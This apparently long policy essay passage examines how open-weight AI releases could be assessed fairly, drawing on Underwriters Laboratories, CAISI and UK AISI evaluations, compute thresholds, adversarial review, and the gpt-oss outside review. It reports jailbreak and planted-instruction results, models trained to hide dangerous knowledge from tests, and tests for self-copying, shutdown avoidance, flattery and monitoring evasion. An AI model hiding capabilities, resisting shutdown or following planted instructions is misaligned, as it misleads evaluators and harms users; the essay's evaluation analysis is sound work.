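Whether developers' representatives should vote depends more on the type of decision than on whether they are labelled open-source. A general rule, such as how many attempts testers should give a model, affects many companies at once and will still apply when the member's own employer wants to publish something. Representatives of open-weight developers could reasonably vote on such rules, as could those of closed-model companies, as long as all AI developers together hold no more than a third of the seats.

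A vote on one release is different because members already know who stands to gain or lose. An open-weight representative might approve a dangerous model out of loyalty to the open-weight cause. They might also want to reject a harmless one, since developers of free models compete with each other for users and attention, often more directly than with closed-model companies. Representatives should be able to question the assessor about a release and publish their objections, but the people who vote on it should have no stake in the outcome.

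## Published tests and stable thresholds: lessons from Underwriters Laboratories

Even a fair panel relies on test results that someone else produced. Outsiders don't have to trust the panel and the testers as much if they can repeat the tests and know in advance which results mean refusal. Makers of electrical goods have worked under a similar system for more than a century. Its best-known laboratory is the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

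### How UL came to be trusted

UL grew out of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected new, unproven wiring. Two regional groups of fire insurers then helped him open a small laboratory above a fire patrol station, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Insurers lost money when faulty equipment started a fire, so they had good reason to want strict tests. They had less reason to worry about tests that failed safe products, the mistake open-weight developers fear most.

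The laboratory ran its first test in March 1894, on an asbestos paper whose maker said it would neither burn nor absorb water. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* records that the paper did not burn but did absorb water. The laboratory reported both findings, which was more useful than a single verdict. An AI assessor could likewise report that a model finds software flaws quickly but gives a novice little help with a pathogen.

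Wernick describes several practices that made UL's later results easier to check and use:

- Published lists: in 1898 the laboratory began listing the fittings and devices that had passed.
- Written standards: UL wrote its first in 1903, for tin-clad fire doors.
- Repeatable tests: in 1922 UL introduced a 25-foot tunnel in which engineers timed how fast a controlled flame spread, so every material faced the same fire.
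- A mark: buyers and insurers could recognise a product that had passed by its label.
- Factory follow-up: from about 1905 inspectors visited manufacturers' plants to check that later products still met the standard. By 1907 they were working in 67 cities.

The 1903 fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which killed about 600 people, showed why labels and follow-up were needed. Merrill described a man who put 10 cents' worth of baking soda in a tin tube and sold it for $3 as a fire extinguisher for the theatre. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned from Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* describes the label service, which it dates to 1906, as partly a response to that equipment.

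UL could also refuse to list a product for years. Electric irons became popular after 1912 but often started fires. Wernick writes that UL listed none until 1926, when it tested one with automatic temperature control. An AI developer might tolerate a long refusal more easily if the reason were as specific as a missing thermostat.

Around 1916, manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' direct support. Manufacturers were now paying for tests of their own products, just as companies pay their own financial auditors, yet UL kept its reputation. Published standards probably helped by leaving less room for favours, and insurers could have stopped relying on UL's label if listed products kept catching fire. Nobody ran an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

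Manufacturers that distrust UL can also go to a competitor, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety in American workplaces, recognises several testing laboratories. Testing against the same written standard limits how far these laboratories can win customers by being lenient, as does the government's power to withdraw its recognition. AI developers could have a similar choice of laboratories, as long as they could not also choose the standard.

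UL tests products, but a companion encyclopedia entry explains that only a government authority can legally approve them, and that many authorities require a test by UL or another laboratory first. An AI assessor could divide the work the same way, with a laboratory measuring the model and a separate panel applying the release threshold.

### UL's business today and its AI certificates

Underwriters Laboratories has split into three organisations. UL Research Institutes studies hazards, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Solutions sells testing and certification. When UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, UL Standards & Engagement was its controlling owner, so the body that writes the standards had a financial stake in the company that charges for testing against them.

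UL Solutions now certifies products that contain AI. In October 2025 it published UL 3115, an outline of requirements. The company says its assessments cover qualities including robustness, privacy, security and freedom from bias. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced that the first certificates had gone to an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform called Omniconn.

UL Solutions' AI safety certificates concern how well a finished product behaves for its owner. They don't address whether publishing a model's weights would help an attacker, so they are little use in deciding whether to release them. UL Solutions also offers training and advice alongside its assessments, according to its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited the advice that financial auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and an assessor of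 open weights should likewise not sell advice to the developers it assesses.

### What an AI assessor would have to publish

An AI assessor can publish much more than a verdict, but it can't publish everything, because a developer that studies a test of dangerous knowledge can train its model to fail the test while keeping most of the knowledge. UL's test for fire doors doesn't have this problem, since a company that studies it will learn to make better fire doors.

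CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has already published assessments of several Chinese models. The fullest recent one is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on an open-weight model. The report is a good guide to what a government assessor can disclose, although CAISI was not deciding whether Z.ai could publish the weights.

| What to publish | Why a critic needs it | What CAISI disclosed about GLM-5.2 |
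|---|---|---|
| Threat model | To know whose misuse the assessor fears, and with what skill and budget | No attacker profile or level of harm for the capability tests |
| Tasks | To judge whether they resemble the real harm | A description of every test, though some of the questions are private |
| Effort | To see how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance | Limits on text and messages, the software around the model, and its settings |
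| Comparison models | To check the baseline | Their names, and which safeguards were on |
| Scoring | To recalculate the results | The measure for each test |
| Uncertainty | To separate real differences from noise | Margins of error for nearly every score |
| Decision rule | To know which results mean refusal | None |

A suspicious developer would care most about the two items missing from CAISI's report, because they determine whether a score passes or fails. They are also the safest items to publish. An assessor reveals no dangerous instructions by announcing that it will reject any model that makes a biology graduate with $20,000 and six months twice as likely to complete a certain laboratory task.

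A published test should specify how much computing a model may use in as much detail as it specifies scoring. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising this limit for an AI agent changes both its measured capability and how fast the whole field seems to advance. In CAISI's main cyber and software tests, each model had a budget of 500,000 or one million weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text). CAISI counted output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23% and all input tokens at a further 2%.

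CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. If a dangerous-capability test were equally sensitive to the prompt, a model might score 52 with a good prompt and fail a cut-off of 50, but score 48 and pass without it. An assessor that kept its prompts and budgets secret could therefore change the result by choosing how hard to test the model.

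### How to check a test that stays secret

An assessor might keep its questions secret because they could help attackers, or because developers might train on them if they leaked. The two problems need different treatment. PortBench, one of CAISI's private tests, requires a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The test is harmless, so CAISI could publish it as soon as it is no longer in use, but CAISI's private questions about sensitive biology might still be dangerous in ten years.

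Advance registration is the protection that takes the least effort. The assessor publishes its plan, including the tests, budgets, scoring and decision rule, before it receives a model, much as medical researchers register drug trials. It can also register secret questions by publishing a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that contains them. Changing one word of the file would change the hash, so anyone who later receives the questions can confirm that the assessor did not swap them after seeing the results. Registration does not make badly chosen questions any better.

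Another remedy is to seal a test and release it later. Suppose an assessor has 200 questions, and every six months it publishes the oldest 50 and replaces them with 50 new ones. Critics can examine every question within two years, and the assessor can use the 150 that carry over to check whether the new ones are harder. The delay addresses leakage but not the risk of publishing hazardous content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, says it is setting up a sequestered testbed where researchers can evaluate technology. A facility like that could hold sealed tests.

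Sealed tests are easier to protect when the assessor can download the model's weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which could expose the questions to the companies operating those services. For an assessor to have the same protection before a release, an open-weight developer would have to give it a copy of the unpublished weights and trust it to keep them secure.

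Hazardous questions need reviewers with security clearance. Open-weight developers could nominate two of them, and closed-model developers another two. The four would read the questions and the raw results, then publish a signed statement on whether the secret material supports the verdict. If all four agreed, a developer would have much better grounds for accepting a result it could not check.

METR's work at Anthropic offers a partial precedent. For its October assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Readers still can't judge that evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it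 plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Requiring clearance lets a government hold up a nominee it dislikes by delaying the paperwork. The law could set a deadline and let the nominating side name a substitute. Commercial secrets are a harder problem. Anthropic said that it redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it would be unlikely to show the same material to a competitor's nominee. Reviewers from both sides are better suited to checking the assessor's questions than a developer's trade secrets.

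### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models appeared in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The main findings were:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
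- When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Agents based on that model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The report also found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less to run. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

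By its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI had a more systematic way to combine results (CAISI 2026). The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, as if models were students and tasks were exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so if DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

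CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested a gap of about two months. These are some of the individual scores:

| Test | Can developers see the questions? | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% | 6 |
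| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly no | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 32% | 71% | 39 |

DeepSeek may have trained on public tests, but that can't fully explain its large gaps on private ones, because the largest gap is on a test that CAISI describes as public. Some public tests are also too easy to separate good models, since no model can score far above 97%. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from only some of the tasks, which makes that figure less certain than the others.

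The Kimi K3 evaluation came closest to a release assessment. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in this area, scored 24%.

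The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders, so even a precise success rate would not measure the danger to a real company.

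A news tracker reported in June that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. But CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports in July, so any such order either did not cover Chinese models or did not last.

### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

Supporters of open models have good reason to object to how the government presented the first DeepSeek report. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. A body with that job may measure accurately, but it is hardly neutral between American closed models and Chinese open ones. The test of political narratives is useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but it is irrelevant to whether a model's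 weights are too dangerous to publish.

CAISI's later reports are more restrained and include results unfavorable to American companies. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. In its December 2025 report, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model yet from a Chinese developer, though still behind leading American models. Had CAISI not published its table of scores, readers could not have seen that Kimi scored highest of all seven models on one mathematics test.

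The choice of comparison models is a more technical problem. The Kimi K3 assessment compares the model with "the most cyber-capable" American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that these models were unnamed and averaged 76.2%. Two weeks earlier, the best American model in the GLM-5.2 report had scored only 57.2% on the same test. The unnamed models were probably newer, but readers can't confirm that or check the average.

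GLM-5.2's score also changed, from 21.4% in its July report to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment. Chance or different settings might explain this, but CAISI does not say which. The difference is harmless in a comparison of models, but if the release threshold had been 23%, GLM-5.2 would have passed one assessment and failed the other.

CAISI also treated safeguards unevenly. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, it switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the capability tests, to measure the most they could do, and left them on for the misuse tests. The Chinese models had no outer safeguards in the misuse tests because people who host a model themselves don't get any. That choice is reasonable for judging misuse, since an attacker wouldn't add filters to an open model, although a business hosting one could.

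The same choice makes open models look less risky in the capability comparison. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack and the best American models reached step 28.5, but the public can't normally use the American models with their safeguards off. For criminal misuse, the relevant comparison is between Kimi K3 and what an American model will do with its safeguards on. CAISI also didn't test versions of GLM-5.2 that had been modified to remove refusals, so its misuse results are a lower bound. Its methods may therefore have favoured open models on this point, despite the government's rhetoric.

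CAISI says it committed to its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results. This is good practice, but the report cites no dated public record of the commitment. One chart in the report shows only the tests on which DeepSeek trailed. Registering the plan publicly would have taken almost no effort and made the eight-month figure harder to dismiss.

### Justified changes and moving goalposts

An assessor should sometimes change its threshold. New evidence might show that attackers need less help than the assessor had thought, or that a new vaccine makes one kind of misuse less harmful. An old test may become so easy that every model passes it, requiring a harder test with an equivalent cut-off. In each case, the assessor could explain the change without mentioning any company.

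Goalpost-moving means changing a test or threshold to alter the result for a particular model or group of developers. It can be hard to prove from a single change, because a biased official can usually find a respectable reason for it. The pattern of changes is better evidence, since an honest assessor should sometimes relax its threshold. If an assessor has revised its threshold five times, always making it stricter soon after an open model passed, developers have reason to be suspicious even if each explanation sounded plausible.

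An assessor can guard against bias by applying each proposed threshold to a fixed set of older models and publishing the results. Suppose that under a new threshold it would have refused six of the last ten open releases and none of the closed ones. The safeguards on closed models may justify this difference, so it would not prove bias, but the assessor would have to defend it before the threshold took effect.

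Changing a test can have the same effect as changing its threshold. If a model scores 45 with a budget of one million tokens and 55 with ten million, raising the budget moves it across a cut-off of 50. The rules for changing a threshold should therefore also cover changes to budgets, scoring and comparison models. CAISI set a good example in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking by warning that the censorship scores were not comparable with earlier ones because it had added questions.

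### How a marginal-risk baseline moves

A marginal-risk baseline rises each time a more capable model is released, so the result of an assessment can depend on its date. Suppose an assessor refuses any open model that scores more than 10 points above the baseline on ExploitBench. It would refuse a model that scores 40 while the baseline is below 30, but not after another release raises the baseline to 30.

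| Baseline | Baseline score | Points added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model in June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | 24 | 16 | Refuse |
| Best open model after Kimi K3's release | 32 | 8 | Approve |
| Top American models with safeguards off | 76 | 0 | Approve |

The developer would have failed in June and passed in August with the same model, because a Chinese company had published another model in the meantime. The developer gains from waiting, and a competitor that accepted a refusal in June has lost two months without any benefit. If the assessor includes closed models with their safeguards off in the comparison, almost any open model would pass.

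Progress is fast enough for this to matter within a single training project. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a rule that let open models have half the capability of the best closed model would permit eight times as much capability after two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its broad capability index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years measured as in the two years before.

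The baseline can also fall. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 after an export-control order, people could do less with the AI services that remained. An assessor that had included those models in its baseline would have had to treat a new open model as riskier than it was the day before, a change no open-weight developer could plan for.

An assessor could limit these swings with two tests. A model would have to score no more than a set amount above the best open model, and also stay below an absolute ceiling. With an increment of 10 points and a ceiling of 50, the model that scores 40 would pass after Kimi K3, but later releases could not climb step by step to 80 without an explicit decision to raise the ceiling. The ceiling will sometimes block a model that adds little to what is already available, and the assessor should admit that any absolute limit has this drawback.

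### Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Governments have often based thresholds on training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, because officials can define it precisely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two such thresholds, 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US export framework that the Trump administration later dropped. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability.

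In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a chart of how well the company's models predict text after their first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that this count includes the later stages of training. A rule that covered only models above 10^26 operations would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

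Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today and the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that new methods in 2026 brought roughly a threefold gain, so this rate is not absurd.

| Year | Operations needed | Covered by a threshold of 10^26? | Covered by a threshold of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 × 10^26 | Just | Yes |
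| 2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Just |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

The threshold also selects the wrong models for assessment. A developer that used today's methods in year 3 could spend 1.2 × 10^26 operations, more than ten times what a better-informed competitor needs, and produce a model well short of the dangerous level. Officials would assess that model but not the competitor's. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that some high-compute models pose little concern and some low-compute models could be risky.

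Lowering the compute threshold each year would keep up with efficiency gains but cover more and more developers. Kumar and Manning already expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If the threshold fell by two thirds every year, small open-weight laboratories might reasonably think the government was targeting them, even if it was only trying to cover the same capability. It would be better to use compute to decide which models need a quick initial test, and never to refuse a release because of compute alone.

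Replacing compute with another single number does not solve the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be a useful assistant. Kaplan objected that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. In the figures Faisal reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

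Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A model is less likely to meet this combined standard by accident, but the assessor has more settings to adjust. Kaplan was also discussing how to slow the development of frontier models, whereas a threshold for publishing weights would need tests of what attackers could do with a modified copy.

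### Rules for changing a threshold

Developers can plan around a strict threshold more easily than an unpredictable one. Five kinds of rules can limit sudden changes to a threshold, and each has a different weakness.

| Rule | What it protects against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change takes effect | A developer finishing an expensive training run under new rules | A known danger may continue during the notice period |
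| Written reasons and evidence | Changes aimed at one model | Officials can write plausible reasons for a biased decision |
| A two-thirds vote | A narrow majority tightening or relaxing the rule at will | A minority can block a necessary change |
| An expiry date | Emergency limits that become permanent | The rule may lapse because of delay or political deadlock |
| Protection for past releases | Punishment for publishing a model that was acceptable at the time | Companies can keep hosting a model that now looks dangerous |

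Advance notice of threshold changes is the most valuable safeguard for developers, provided it is long enough to cover a training run. If a rule required notice but set no minimum period, a week's warning would satisfy it and help nobody. Six months seems a sensible starting point for ordinary changes, and developers who had already registered a training run could ask to be assessed under the old threshold.

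That protection needs an exception, because some newly discovered dangers are too serious to wait for. The assessor could impose an emergency limit for 90 days, publish as much of the evidence as is safe, and let the limit expire unless two thirds of the panel vote to keep it. The developer should get a free reassessment, since it followed the rules it was given.

Expiry dates work less well for the main threshold. People who wanted more releases could win by delaying the vote if a lapse left no limit, and people who wanted fewer could do the same if a lapse blocked every release. The old threshold should stay in force until the panel agrees on a new one, and the panel should review it on a fixed date so that it does not survive through neglect.

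A developer should not face a penalty for a release that met the threshold in force at the time. For open weights, this protection has less of a downside than it might seem, because nobody can recall the copies anyway. But it should cover only the weights that the assessor examined. If the developer trains the model further and publishes the result, that is a new release, and the current threshold should apply.

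## Adversarial review

In an adversarial review, someone has the job of attacking an assessment before it becomes final. Anyone can criticise an assessment once it is published, but nobody is obliged to, and by then it may be too late to affect the decision.

An adversarial reviewer builds the best case for the opposite conclusion to the assessor's, which ordinary peer reviewers rarely do when they check whether work is sound. The reviewer criticises the assessor's measurements and reasoning, while security testers, or red teamers, attack the model itself, for example by trying to get past its safeguards. Adversarial review happens before the decision, when the assessor can still easily change the measurements and reasoning, whereas an appeal comes afterwards.

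The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two checks that an adversarial review could combine. Outsiders can replicate the developer's results by rerunning its tests, or they can review the methodology to assess whether the tests measure the right thing. A methodology review can show that a method overestimates or underestimates risk, but it can't catch mistakes in running the tests.

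A reviewer must look for errors that overstate risk as well as errors that understate it. Suppose an assessor makes ten debatable choices. Five each raise its risk estimate by half a point and five each lower it by half a point, so the errors cancel out. A critic who looks only for understated risk then persuades the assessor to correct three of the choices that lowered the estimate. Every correction is justified, but the estimate rises by 1.5 points and becomes less accurate.

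In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet military power. The organisers deliberately chose people who took a gloomier view than the agency, and set up no team to argue that the agency had overestimated the threat. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it turned out to have.

### The science court

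The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967, which soon became known as the science court. Kantrowitz worried that scientists who advised governments mixed facts with their own politics. In 1976 a presidential task force worked out a procedure:

1. An agency picks a decision that depends on disputed facts.
2. A case manager for each side lists the factual claims that matter, with evidence.
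3. Each case manager accepts or challenges the other's claims, and a mediator tries to narrow the differences.
4. At a public hearing, the two sides cross-examine each other on the remaining claims. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields who have no stake in the dispute.
5. The judges publish their view of the facts but do not recommend a policy.

The government never ran the trial that the task force wanted. In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers worried about their health, but they also doubted that the line was needed and resented losing land to it. They wanted the hearing to cover all of these issues. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the power companies built the line.

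The nearest thing to a science court was probably an FDA board of inquiry on the sweetener aspartame. The FDA approved aspartame in 1974, then suspended the approval after objections and doubts about the manufacturer's studies. In 1980 the board, made up of three outside scientists, heard both sides. It rejected the claim that aspartame caused brain damage but wanted more research on brain tumours before the sweetener went on sale. In 1981 a new FDA commissioner interpreted the tumour studies differently, overruled the board and approved aspartame.

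A science court for open-weight models would probably face the farmers' objection. A hearing about facts can help when developers dispute what a model can do, but not when they dispute whether anyone should be able to stop them from publishing it.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together. They write down exactly where they disagree, choose a neutral arbiter, and record what each expects to happen. The arbiter oversees the study, and everyone publishes the result jointly, with separate comments if they still disagree about what it means.

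Joint experiments worked well for the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. They designed the experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator and published the explanation in 1988. Much of the difference arose because Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had given reasons for them. Two AI assessors who get different scores from the same model may likewise find that one of them gave it better instructions.

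In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much larger question: whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the answer (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried participants were AI experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The two groups spent weeks debating and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds.

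| Camp | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The researchers found little sign that the camps had simply misunderstood each other, or that they expected very different things in the next few years. The camps disagreed about what would happen later, and about how much evidence it should take to believe in a drastic break with the past. One of the best test questions was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

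This suggests that even a good discussion may not settle how dangerous AI is. Release assessors can ask much narrower questions, such as whether a model helps beginners with a particular task, and testers can answer some of those within weeks. But panel members who start as far apart as these two camps will probably still disagree about what the answers imply.

### Paired teams

A quicker procedure is to have two teams write opposing cases. Nobody has tried exactly this for an open-weight release, but it could work as follows:

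1. The assessor gives both teams its draft, the raw results, the same budget and equal access to the model.
2. One team writes the strongest case for release, and the other the strongest case against it.
3. The teams swap papers and mark each claim as accepted or disputed. For each disputed claim, they name a result that would change their minds.
4. The assessor replies in writing and corrects its draft, and the panel receives all the documents.

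Some evidence suggests that opposing arguments help people who can't check the facts themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they had not read. When two people who had read the story argued for different answers, the judges were right 84% of the time. When they heard from only one person, who argued for a wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. However, the debaters could show the judges genuine quotations from the story, and evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon is rarely so clear.

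Each team should preferably believe the case it argues. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Open-weight developers should therefore appoint the team that argues for release, since an official assigned to argue for it might do so badly.

### The outside review of gpt-oss

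The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 is one of the best documented for an open-weight model. To estimate the worst an attacker could do with the model, OpenAI made it as capable as it could in biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. OpenAI then asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories could have run such large experiments.

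The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test methods, and early results from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. SecureBio separately tested a modified version of gpt-oss. But METR (2025) describes a narrow assignment in which recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights.

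The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that it acted on 11. These are some of the main ones:

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| State what money, skill and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Adopted |
| Train the modified model on material closer to a key biology test | Adopted |
| Check that the key biology test is reliable | Adopted, and added a similar test with unpublished questions |
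| Separate refusals from questions the model could not answer | Adopted |
| Let the model make several attempts and use the best one in every test | Declined, because it expected little further gain |
| Drop the key biology test from the danger criteria | Declined, because the test gave a unique safety signal |
| Compare the model with closed ones, counting refusals as zero | Declined, because closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in tasks |
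| Publish clear criteria for a dangerous model | Partly addressed, in METR's view |

Reviewers had labelled all three declined recommendations as urgent. If the recommendations had changed anything, they would probably have made gpt-oss look riskier. Extra attempts tend to raise a model's scores, and counting refusals as zero could only lower the scores of closed competitors. METR notes that the key biology test was the only one of four on which OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model, had not beaten the experts. Without that test, a model like o3 might have counted as dangerous. OpenAI's reasons for declining are plausible, but it wanted to publish and made the final decision on each recommendation.

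The review also looked mainly for understated risk, because OpenAI had asked for better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities. This focus made sense because the developer was estimating the risk of its own model. But a reviewer looking for overstated risk would have objected to one biology comparison, in which OpenAI's modified gpt-oss could browse the web while the competing open models were unmodified and could not. The difference probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do.

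The baseline then changed during the review. SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, the strongest open model available at the time. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out soon afterwards, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with gpt-oss. OpenAI may well have been right, but because its comparison favoured release and the outside group's counted against it, an independent reviewer should have repeated OpenAI's tests.

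OpenAI told METR that it had internal, pre-registered thresholds for dangerous biological capability, but did not share them. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an early draft, though it says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI says it incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight.

The review clearly improved OpenAI's estimate, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its reasons for declining advice. But a compulsory assessment shouldn't follow this model, because it gives the developer too much control over the critics. The same problem has come up since. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises an October 2026 Reuters investigation, reports that both companies cited trade secrets in trying to control what outside auditors published.

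### Whether rival companies should review each other

Competing laboratories have the skills and computers that most outside reviewers lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Dataconomy adds that each gave the other access to versions with reduced safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things.

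Anthropic's review of OpenAI's models was mixed. It criticised some for helping too readily with simulated misuse, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. However, the models were already on sale, so neither company could block a release with a harsh report. Each company also knew that the other would be reviewing its models, which gave each some leverage over the other. If OpenAI reviewed a university group's open model, the group would have no such leverage over OpenAI.

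Even these two companies have struggled to repeat the exercise. Early in 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a binding agreement that would have covered only released models and barred each from keeping the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons.

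In July 2026, Elon Musk suggested that AI companies give competitors a week or two of early access to new models, with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a security problem (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September, he proposed that leading American and Chinese companies evaluate each other's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Each company would run its own safety tests through an online connection, and auditors could search the logs for signs of copying (华尔街见闻).

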